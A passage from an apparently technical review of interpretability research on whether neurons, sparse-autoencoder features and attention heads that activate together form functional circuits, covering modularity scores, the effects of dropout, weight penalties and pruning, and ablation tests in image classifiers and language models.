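| Full model, all neurons | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |

Co-activation groups beat random groups by 1.3 to 4.0 points, so they contain neurons that tend to be needed together. But random groups also come close to the full model, so these scores are a weak test of whether a group is meaningful. A layer with 5% of its neurons on has about 205 active neurons, which would fit in 7 perfectly sorted groups, and the router could choose about 26. Co-activation and weight clusters also tie, as one would expect if similar incoming weights are the main reason neurons in a layer are active together.

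The methods differed more with a cruder router, which represented each group by the incoming weights of one neuron picked at random from it. Co-activation groups then scored 85.3, 68.5 and 54.7 on the three tasks, against 70.6, 36.4 and 41.8 for weight clusters and 65.9, 36.3 and 29.2 for random groups. Evidently, one neuron from a co-activation group predicts fairly well when the others are needed.

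The method depends on ReLU. BERT uses GELU, so Zhang and colleagues first replaced it with ReLU and continued training for 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the original training. The converted model scored 93.1 on SST-2, down from 93.5, and most inputs activated less than 10% of its neurons.

These groups are not circuits in the sense used here. All 32 neurons in a group are in the same layer, and the partition doesn't show which group in the next layer uses their output. Every neuron belongs to exactly one group, and all groups are the same size because equal-sized groups run faster. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 because smaller groups require more computation for routing and larger ones include too many idle neurons.

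### Do the groups have functions?

A group of neurons that a layer needs together might still have a recognisable function. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for such functions in T5 using 576 yes-or-no distinctions. Of these, 529 concerned the sense of an ambiguous word, 39 concerned the truth of statements about a given kind of fact, and 8 came from standard language tasks. For each distinction, they measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answer and marked the 1% of neurons in each layer that predicted it best. They then used the MoEfication method to divide each layer's neurons into 16 groups and counted the groups that contained more marked neurons than chance was likely to produce.

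By this test, 12% of the groups specialised in the language tasks, compared with 0.7% of random groups. The figures were 21% and 6% for facts, and 34% and 25% for word senses. Random groups often passed the word-sense test because it treats the distinctions as independent, while in a trained network the same neurons tend to be good at several. The random groups are therefore the fairer baseline, and the evidence for specialised groups is much stronger for language tasks than for word senses.

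They also divided each layer more finely, into 96 groups, and added random noise to the groups in the last four layers that best predicted the answers on four datasets. Disturbing 10% of these groups, or about 3% of all the groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. For comparison, they disturbed an equal number of neurons chosen individually for their predictive power. Disturbing whole groups reduced accuracy more once the share of disturbed neurons passed 6%, including on five datasets not used to choose the groups.

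Zhang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate, but redundancy could produce the same result. If the neurons in a group duplicate one another, damaging scattered neurons leaves some copies intact, whereas damaging the whole group affects every copy. The experiment shows that the groups matter to the tasks, but not whether their neurons cooperate or duplicate one another.

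Switch Transformer is built with separate expert blocks from the start, so experts can be removed by preventing the router from choosing them. After fine-tuning, a version restricted to the specialised experts averaged 74.45 on seven tasks, compared with 72.78 for a version restricted to an equal number of other experts and 73.23 for the unrestricted model. These differences are small, but fine-tuning gave the remaining experts a chance to compensate for the removed ones.

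During T5's training, the ranking of groups by function had largely settled after about 15% of the steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but random groups settled more slowly than these groups, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Features that occur together

Sparse autoencoders set all but a few of their features to exactly zero on each input, even when the model's own neurons are never exactly zero. This makes the features well suited to counting co-activations, though it doesn't show that they are better circuit components than neurons. In one of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, an average of 64 of 32,768 features, or 1 in 512, were active at a time.

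Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often such features are active on the same token in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This discounts features that are nearly always on. If one feature is active on half of all tokens and another on 1%, always alongside the first, their similarity is 0.02. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens, and share half of those tokens, have a similarity of 0.33. They then removed weak links between features until no connected cluster had more than 200 features.

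Even with exact zeros, Clarke and colleagues used a threshold in GPT-2 Small, counting a feature as active only above a strength of 1.5 to reduce noise. In Gemma, many features were active together on the marker that opens each text but had nothing else obvious in common. Clarke and colleagues had to exclude such markers before sensible clusters appeared.

One cluster in GPT-2 Small has eight features for days of the week. Seven each respond to a single day. The eighth is active alongside the others, and its combination with any of them indicates that the day's name has no space in front of it. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like another feature for Tuesday. A second cluster has five features for the word "how", which separate questions ("How did you guys meet?") from statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). When the use is ambiguous, several features are weakly active at once.

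Clarke and colleagues checked these clusters by reading the text that activated them and plotting the features' joint activity along its main directions of variation. The days of the week formed a ring in the right order. Such checks can show that a cluster represents something coherent but, as with any group of features from a single layer, not how the model computes or uses it.

The clusters also depend on the autoencoder. When Clarke and colleagues widened the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small from 768 features to 49,152, without changing the language model, features occurred together less often and the clusters shrank. They suggest that a narrow autoencoder may have to combine a feature for "red" with one for "circle", while a wide one can have a single feature for "red circle". Some clusters also have gaps that are hard to explain. A cluster in Gemma covers the number words from "two" to "ten"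 but leaves out "one", although the autoencoder has a feature for it.

### One concept or several parts?

Work by Bhalla and colleagues gives a reason to expect clusters like the days of the week. A concept with a range of values may occupy a curve or surface, which a single direction can't cover. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they found that some features for calendar years respond to the last digit, and so are active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade, so it takes several features together to identify a year.

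To keep mutually exclusive features together, they grouped features by the size of their Ising couplings and ignored the sign. This method could put ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in the same group. They then kept only groups whose activity varied along a few main directions. The couplings within a group can also have mixed signs, which suggests that many overlapping features jointly represent a concept. The autoencoders they trained on Llama mostly represented concepts in this mixed way, which is the hardest to group reliably.

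Their test on artificial data used 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, mixed four at a time. For Llama, they used labelled examples to choose three features each for colours, days and temperature, then compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is on given that another is. Pearson correlation and the angle between the features' directions did not. This was a small test, with only nine features. When applied to all 32,768 features, the Ising method recovered known concepts including temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one concerning uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

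Bhalla and colleagues also showed that some of the underlying concepts affect the model's behaviour. When they moved Llama's internal state from its average position for Wednesday towards its position for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. Because they located these positions using labelled prompts, the experiment is evidence for the concepts but doesn't show whether an Ising group includes all the features that matter. Such a group is best understood as one concept split across several features. It could serve as a single node in a circuit, but finding the edges would take another method.

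### Groups that span layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped autoencoder features across many layers of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a prompt, such as a request for China's capital, and took the five most active features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After discarding features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a candidate group.

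They then tested the candidates by ablation, and usually only two or three per prompt had a large effect. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China group set to zero, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw, Rome and Paris, which are still capitals, but of the wrong countries. Deng and colleagues could also swap one country for another, for example by switching off the China group and strengthening the Nigeria group. Over ten countries, such swaps produced the intended answer 96% of the time. The rate was 75% for swapping words in translation tasks and 48% for swapping verbs in tasks such as forming the past tense or giving a synonym.

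This is good evidence that co-activation among sparse features can find groups with a predictable effect on the output. However, Deng and colleagues used ablations to choose among the candidate groups, and for translation and verbs they had to merge several candidates. The evidence for links between layers is weaker. Two features that are active only on the same single token of a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1. The residual stream also carries information forward from layer to layer, so a feature for China in one layer and its counterpart in the next will be active together even if the model computes nothing new in between. Setting the whole group to zero removes China from every layer at once, so the answer would change whether or not any feature in the group helps to produce the next.

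## Do dropout, weight penalties and pruning make circuits easier to find?

Grouping units by co-activation would work better if training left each function in its own group of units. Dropout, weight penalties and pruning might have that effect, since each limits how units can depend on one another. Engineers use these methods mainly to reduce overfitting or make a network smaller, but several studies have measured whether they also divide a network into modules, which are groups of units with distinct functions.

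### What each method does to a network

Dropout sets a random fraction p of a layer's activations to zero on every training pass, and usually multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. No units are dropped after training. We might expect dropout to spread each function across several units, because the network can't depend on any one unit that is often missing.

Dropout also gives the network a reason to make copies. Suppose a later neuron needs a signal s, and n identical units each supply an equal share of it. The later neuron receives s on average, with a variance of

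s²p / ((1 − p)n)

If p is 0.5, a single unit delivers either 0 or 2s, with variance s². With four copies, the variance falls to s²/4, and dropout removes all four on only 1 pass in 16.

With a weight penalty, training minimises the error plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. For an L2 penalty, or weight decay, this term is λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and for an L1 penalty it is λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). As with activations, an L1 penalty can reduce weak connections to zero, while an L2 penalty tends to leave many small ones. The two also differ when units are duplicated. Suppose two units carry the same signal and a later neuron must receive it with a total weight of 1. The L2 penalty is λ if all the weight is on one unit, but λ/2 if it is split equally between them. The L1 penalty is λ either way. One might therefore expect L1 to separate functions by removing weak links between them, and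 L2 to spread connections over whatever duplicates exist.

Pruning deletes weights, usually the smallest, and continues training so that the remaining weights can compensate. Two fully connected layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them. Pruning 90% of these leaves about 6,554, an average of about 26 incoming connections per neuron. Connections between functions that don't depend on each other should be among the first removed. But two functions can still share a neuron, and a neuron with 26 inputs may be active on every example.

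### A score for modularity

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how well a layer divides into groups using the modularity score Q, which comes from network science. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of units. It sets each unit's similarity to itself to zero and rescales the table so that its entries add up to 1. For a given division into groups,

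Q = Σ (e − a²)

where the sum runs over the groups. For each group, e is the share of all similarity that lies between its own members, and a is the share in its members' rows of the table, including their similarity to outsiders. The term a² is the internal similarity one would expect if similarity ignored the groups. An algorithm then searches for the division with the highest Q and chooses the number of groups as it goes.

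Take a layer with two sets of four identical units, and suppose that similarity is 1 within a set and 0 across sets. Each set has half of the total similarity, all of it internal, so e and a are both ½ and

Q = 2(½ − ¼) = 0.5

This is the highest possible score for two groups, even though two units could compute everything the layer does. Deleting three units from each set and adding their outgoing weights to those of the fourth would leave the output unchanged. A layer can therefore get a high modularity score just because its units are redundant.

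Q also depends on the contrast between similarities, not their overall level. In the same layer, similarities of 1 within sets and 0.5 across sets give a Q of 0.1, and so do similarities of 0.2 within sets and 0.1 across sets. The division with the highest Q can also split a circuit. Four copies of ReLU(x) and four of ReLU(−x) have absolute correlations of 1 within each set and 0.47 across sets. The best division has a Q of about 0.12 and puts the two halves of the absolute-value circuit in different groups.

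### Dropout makes units more alike

In their first experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings: 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%, nine strengths of L2 penalty and seven of L1. They discarded 21 networks with an accuracy below 80% and analysed the other 249.

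They compared units in four ways. In the table, a and b are the activations of two units in the same layer, x is the image, y is the set of ten output scores, and L is the error. E is the average over images, and each measure uses the absolute value of the result.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | cov(a, b) | Responses across images |
| Input sensitivity | E[∂a/∂x · ∂b/∂x] | Which pixels affect the units |
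| Output sensitivity | E[∂y/∂a · ∂y/∂b] | Which output scores the units affect |
| Loss Hessian | E[∂²L/∂a∂b] | Whether one unit's effect on the error depends on the other |

A second version of each measure corrects for scale, as correlation does for covariance, which makes eight in total.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many units, L1 to raise Q by thinning the links between groups, and L2 to make little difference. They also expected the eight measures to agree. All four predictions were at least partly wrong.

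Dropout raised Q the most, especially on the measures based on responses to inputs, and more in the first hidden layer than in the second. The number of groups hardly changed and was rarely above six, but similarity within groups rose relative to similarity across them. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that a copy can supply the missing information when a unit drops out. The rise in Q alone doesn't prove this, because Q would also rise if different groups became less alike, but the variance formula gives a separate reason to expect copies.

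L2 also raised Q, though less than dropout did. L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. The two penalties left similar proportions of weights near zero, which may be why their results were similar.

The published version of the study adds wider and deeper networks. With 256 neurons per layer, dropout still raised Q, but its lead over the penalties was much smaller. In these wider networks, L1 began to raise Q on the measures based on effects on outputs, until the penalty became strong enough to damage accuracy. With five hidden layers of 64 neurons, dropout's lead on the input-based measures was larger than in the original networks, mainly because of the early layers. The results evidently depend on width, and even the wider networks are tiny by current standards.

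### Similar inputs and similar effects

The two input-based measures, covariance and input sensitivity, produced largely similar groups, as did the two output-based measures. But the input-based groups had little in common with the output-based groups, even in the same layer of the same network.

This disagreement could be accidental, because a layer may have several very different divisions with almost equal scores. To check, Lange and colleagues took the groups found with one measure and computed their Q under another. They found the same split between input-based and output-based measures.

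In the absolute-value network, output sensitivity and input sensitivity give opposite results. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) feed the output with a weight of 1, so their scaled output sensitivity is 1. The disconnected copy of ReLU(x) has no effect on the output, so its similarity to either of them is 0. With input sensitivity, ReLU(x) and its copy match perfectly, while ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have a similarity of 0 because ReLU(x) responds to changes in x only when x is positive and ReLU(−x) only when x is negative.

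Output-based measures are closer to what a circuit requires, but they don't identify circuits either. Two neurons may both raise the score for the digit 3, one by detecting its upper curve and the other its lower curve, without either using the other's result. Much of the agreement between the output-based measures was also present in untrained networks, so that part doesn't show that the networks learned anything. Training did slightly increase the agreement between input-based and output-based groups.

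### Clusters in the weights

One can also leave activations out and look for groups in the wiring. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each network into a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges have the absolute values of the weights. This discards the biases and the difference between excitation and inhibition. They then looked for groups with strong internal connections and weak external ones, using the normalised cut:

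n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight attached to its neurons)

The sum runs over the groups, and an edge inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each of its ends. A lower cut means the network is easier to divide.

Suppose two layers have two neurons each, and each neuron connects to its partner in the other layer with weight 1 and to the other neuron in that layer with weight 0.1. Each neuron's weights total 1.1, so each pair's total is 2.2, of which 0.2 leaves the pair. The cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18. If all four weights are 1, each pair's total is 4, of which 2 leaves the pair, so the cut is 1.0. Dividing the cut by the number of groups, here two, gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves it, which is 9% in the first network and 50% in the second.

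Uneven weights make a graph easier to cut, even if training did not arrange them usefully. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the trained network had a lower cut than all 50 shuffled versions. They trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and small convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide the same filters across the whole image. They also trained a version of VGG-16, a larger CNN, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. In the CNNs, each node was a channel, which holds the output of one filter. They looked for 12 groups in each network, both before and after pruning it to 90% sparsity.

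The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the trained network beat all 50 shuffles. The MLPs and small CNNs in the table were trained on MNIST.

| Training | MLP | MLP, pruned | Small CNN | Small CNN, pruned | VGG | VGG, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
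| Dropout and L2 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 4 |

No method worked across all three kinds of network. In MLPs, ordinary training was enough to produce a lower cut than in the shuffled versions. Pruning lowered the cut further, from 10.02 to 8.88, and dropout and pruning together lowered it to 8.35. Pruned VGG networks had lower cuts than their shuffled versions only with dropout. In small CNNs, pruning removed the advantage gained from L2.

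Before pruning, MLPs trained with L1 had an average cut of 9.06, while shuffled versions of the same networks averaged 6.50, so the trained networks were harder to divide than the same weights in random order. Without the comparison with shuffles, L1 would have seemed to help, because it lowered the average cut from 10.02. L2 sometimes produced networks with a cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the problem disappeared, which is reasonable but makes the L2 results harder to interpret.

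Even in the networks with better scores, the groups are far from separate. A cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means about 70% of an average group's connection weight goes to other groups, compared with about 86% in an untrained MLP. Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Each was more clusterable than nearly all of its 100 shuffled versions, but some margins were very small. For example, ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, while its shuffled versions averaged 4.185.

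Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in this study. The four-neuron example shows how copies could affect the comparison with shuffles. Two of the six ways to arrange its two large and two small weights give the low cut of 0.18, so a third of all shuffles match the original. Replacing each neuron with two copies and halving the weights between the layers keeps the later neurons' inputs the same, so the network computes the same function. The cut is still 0.18, but only 18 of the 12,870 possible arrangements reach it, or about 1 in 715, so the network now has a lower cut than almost all of its shuffles.

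### When the task itself has separate parts

The structure of the task also affected the results, so copies are not the whole explanation. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two narrow digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. Before pruning, all five MLPs trained on the sums beat their shuffles, compared with two of the five trained on matching digits. After pruning, the counts were five and three.

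The groups also depended on learning, as gradient descent and pruning alone did not produce them. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their cuts were about the same as those of their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had lower cuts than their shuffled versions.

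Another experiment gave evidence against the idea that different parts of a network handle different kinds of input. Its dataset mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If the network handled the two kinds of image in separate parts, the mixture should have given a lower cut than either kind alone. The mixture's cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. None of these experiments shows what an individual group computes, because showing that would require ablating the group.

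### Few connections do not guarantee separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, fixed a network's wiring in advance and tested whether its modules took on separate functions. Each network had two fully connected modules of 100 neurons, with a fraction p of the possible connections between them present in each direction. Each module saw one MNIST digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were even or both odd, and the other digit otherwise. A module could do its part by recognising its own digit and receiving a single bit from the other module indicating whether the other digit was odd.

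In this study Q measures the wiring itself, with connections in place of similarities. For two equal modules it is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

This is 0 when everything is connected and approaches 0.5 as the links between the modules disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digit each module could identify. They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best for recognising a given digit and counted how many lay in each module. They also tested how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. For each measure, they compared a module's result for its own digit with its result for the other module's digit.

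On the retraining and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. The measure based on selected weights rose sooner, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 would look clearly modular on a wiring diagram but could have almost no specialisation. One link may be enough to carry the necessary bit, but a hundred can carry a good deal of information about the digit itself, and nothing in the training discourages the modules from using that information.

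Béna and Goodman (2025) later found much the same in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. With modules of 25 neurons, specialisation was still weak at a Q above 0.4. It was stronger when modules were small, had few links, and saw only their own digit. It did not emerge when the two digits were usually the same, since each module could then infer the other's digit from its own. Specialisation also changed over the time steps of a single input, so a fixed label for each module would describe only part of what it does.

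These networks perform a hand-built task, but they are a direct counterexample to the assumption that sparse links imply separate functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowers accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles. Its alternative is to make groups of neurons compete for inputs, so that only some groups process each one. This produced groups whose activity correlates with particular classes of input, at nearly the original accuracy. These correlations do not show how each group affects the output.

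### Dropout in transformers

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, studied how dropout affects performance and editing in transformers, but did not study circuits. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia from scratch with different amounts of dropout and found that models without dropout performed better. They then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, such as which object belongs with a given subject.

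Edits made with MEND, which converts gradients into weight changes, succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout. Edits made with ReFT, which changes internal activations instead of weights, showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to change. This is consistent with the near-copies that Lange and colleagues inferred in small networks. But Liu and colleagues did not look for the copies directly, and other differences between the models could have affected the editing.

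Dropout is less relevant to many recent language models than to older ones. Liu and colleagues note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 10%, while the developers of LLaMA reported none. In the experiment by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, damaging whole groups of T5's neurons did more harm than damaging scattered ones. Redundancy in T5 could explain this result, and dropout is one possible source of that redundancy.

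### A better score without a different computation

A network can become much more clusterable without any visible change in what it does. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron of an MLP one of ten tags before training. They multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6, then trained and pruned the network as usual. The final cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.88 from an ordinary start, and both kinds of network had a test accuracy of about 98%. Neither the cut nor the accuracy shows whether the computation inside changed. This initialization had little effect in CNNs.

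Dropout probably changes more than the score, because it appears to increase redundancy. This mostly makes circuits harder to find, since redundant copies dominate groups based on co-activation and weaken the effect of ablating a single unit. If four copies supply a signal equally, removing one lowers the signal by only a quarter, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the unit hardly matters.

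A more practical benefit of pruning is that it leaves a tenth as many connections to examine. Pruning can also change which neurons influence which others, and the experiment with sums of digits suggests that the remaining connections partly follow the structure of the task. But each neuron in these pruned networks still has about 26 inputs, and most connection weight crosses between groups, so the wiring does not show where one circuit ends and another begins. Even in the much sparser transformer that Gao and colleagues trained, the weights alone were not enough to identify which connections the model used to close a string.

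## What happens when groups found by co-activation are removed from the network?

If a group of co-active units computes something the network needs for a task, removing the group should make the network worse at that task. To test this, researchers ablate the group, ablate random groups of the same size, and compare how much performance drops.

Random groups are needed for comparison because removing almost any part of a network can do some harm. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on a set of maths word problems by an average of 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Comparing against random groups can also change the conclusion. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), freezing the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule at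 their average activation lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but freezing random units lowered it by 5.82%. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which removing hidden states selected for syntax did about as much damage as removing random ones.

Removing a group can worsen the network's output, leave it unchanged or improve it, and small changes to the absolute-value network can produce each outcome. Removing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) makes the output zero for every input, as one would expect of a circuit. Removing two disconnected copies of ReLU(x) changes nothing, although they are always active together. If a badly trained version of the network had an extra neuron that added ½ReLU(x) to the answer, removing that neuron would improve the output. A lack of change is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a group may also have little effect when units outside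 it can do the same job.

### Groups of neurons in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran this test on several image classifiers. They grouped each network's neurons once by the absolute weights between them and once by the squared Spearman correlation between their activations. Spearman correlation compares the rank order of two quantities, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship. They measured it before the ReLU set negative sums to zero. By this measure, the two halves of the absolute-value circuit, whose sums are x and −x, have a squared correlation of 1 and would go into the same group, along with the disconnected copy.

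Each network was divided into 16 groups, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, and each group was split by layer. Each of the resulting parts was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A part's importance was the drop in test accuracy when it was removed.

Two numbers summarise the results. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is a group's rank by damage as a fraction of the 20 groups compared, so that a low p means unusually high damage. Random groupings would average 0.98. The effect measure is the average of

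2x / (x + μ)

where x is the damage from a group and μ is the average damage from its random controls. A value of 1 means equal damage, and 1.13 means about 30% more. The table gives both numbers for groups found by clustering the whole network at once.

| Network | Fisher, weights | Fisher, activations | Effect, weights | Effect, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
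| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Every Fisher statistic is above 0.98, yet more than half of the effect measures are below 1. This is possible because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to groups whose removal does exceptional damage. If four groups out of ten did more damage than all their controls and the other six did less than all of theirs, the statistic would still be about 1.49. So clustering found a larger number of important groups than chance would, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

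Hod and colleagues also measured coherence, meaning how much the neurons in a group respond to the same thing. One measure was how strongly a single computer-generated image could excite the whole group. Most groupings did better than random. In the CIFAR-10 network, the effect measure was 1.33 for co-activation groups and 0.87 for weight groups. But neurons that vary together are easier to excite together, so for co-activation groups this measure partly repeats the criterion that formed them. Another measure was whether removing a group harmed some image classes much more than others. On average, the groups were less specific to particular classes than random groups, in every network and with both grouping methods.

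Neither weights nor activations gave clearly better groups overall. A workshop follow-up by Casper, Hod and colleagues, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", but Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, adds that not all the groups are important and coherent.

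### Groups of attention heads in language models

Xu tested removal on attention heads in two ordinary transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B. Xu marked each head as on or off relative to its median, fitted the Ising model, and grouped the heads by spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The strength of each link was the absolute value of the coupling. For each test, Xu chose one group, set its heads' outputs to zero, and compared the result with the results for five random groups.

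*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) describes the two sets of inputs, each with 2,000 examples. In each synthetic example, a random pair of tokens, A and B, appears among filler, and A appears again at the end. The model should predict B, a form of copying known as induction. The natural-text set uses places where the correct next token has occurred earlier in the passage.

Xu measured damage in three ways. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, accuracy is how often the model ranks that token first, and the target logit is that token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The table shows how each changed. OLMoE has two rows because Xu found its group using only 637 of the examples.

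| Test | Heads removed | Loss before | Change in loss | Change in loss, random groups | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | 9.47 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −0.75 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | 9.92 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | – | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | 6.03 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −17.4 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | 5.96 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −6.8 | −3.00 |
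| OLMoE, the 637 examples | 22 | 4.20 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.7 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, the other 1,363 | 22 | 7.65 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +1.2 | +0.24 |

The clearest damage was in OLMo on natural text. Removing ten heads from the first two layers cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing any of the random groups slightly lowered the loss. In Pythia, removing nine heads from the first four layers cut accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% but hardly changed the loss.

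On the synthetic inputs, the OLMo group had five heads, all in the first layer. Removing them did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in that layer. Pythia's group was much less distinct, with 25 heads spread over seven layers, and Xu calls the result a weak pass. Within the same model, the groups found on synthetic text had little overlap with those found on natural text.

### A group whose removal lowered the loss

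Xu identified the most isolated group of heads on the 637 natural-text examples where OLMoE's heads did show some grouping. The group had 22 heads in eight layers. Removing it lowered the loss on both these examples and the other set, by much more than when Xu removed random heads. If the heads had performed a function specific to inputs like the 637 examples, removing them should have raised the loss on those inputs and had less effect elsewhere. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise on these inputs.

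This is a useful counterexample because the heads' grouping had already proved stronger than chance. But it is less one-sided than Xu suggests, because the evidence is mixed on the 637 examples where Xu found the group. The target logit there fell about three standard deviations further than in the controls. Xu counts this as a change in the wrong direction, even though the study's own criteria treat a falling target logit as damage. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the controls. On the other 1,363 examples, all three measures improved, so the heads were unhelpful there.

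Xu also tested whether a head's attention pattern indicates when the head starts to matter during training. After OLMo had trained on 2 billion tokens, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token already reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads, even though these heads did not yet attend to that token. Early in Pythia's training, by contrast, removing heads that already attended strongly to the previous token did not reduce accuracy. So a recognisable attention pattern, like co-activation, does not guarantee function.

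### Why the three measures disagree

If zⱼ is the logit of token j, the loss is

loss = log(Σ exp(zⱼ)) − z_target

Adding the same number to every logit changes the target logit but not the loss or accuracy. In Pythia's natural-text test, the target logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the log-sum-exp of all the logits must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' logits therefore fell almost as much as the correct token's. Xu interprets the small change in loss as a sign that later layers partly rebuild what the removed heads supplied. That may be so, but a general drop in all the logits would also leave the loss nearly unchanged. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the heads matter than the fall in the target logit.

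An ablation can also improve a model's loss while making its accuracy worse. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.001 on another. Its average loss is 3.51 and its accuracy is 50%. If an ablation changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.05, and another token now ranks first on both examples, accuracy falls to zero but the average loss improves to 2.10. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so an ablation can lower the loss by making the model less confident.

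This may be why random ablations lowered the loss on natural text. OLMo's starting loss of 6.03 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400 for the correct token, even though that token was its first choice 28% of the time. The model must have been very confident in wrong answers on many of the other examples. Xu recommends treating the target logit as the main measure, but that logit can shift without changing any prediction, so it is a poor choice by itself. Measuring the gap between the target's logit and those of its competitors would avoid this problem.

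### How much do these tests prove?

The number of controls limits what one can conclude from each test. With five random groups as controls, a sixth random group would do more damage than all of them one time in six. Hod and colleagues used 19 controls, which lowers the chance to one in 20. Xu also reports how many standard deviations separate a group from its controls, but five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In OLMo's natural-text test, the loss was 36 standard deviations above the controls, largely because the controls happened to give very similar results. If they had varied as much as the synthetic controls, the same difference would be about 2.3 standard deviations.

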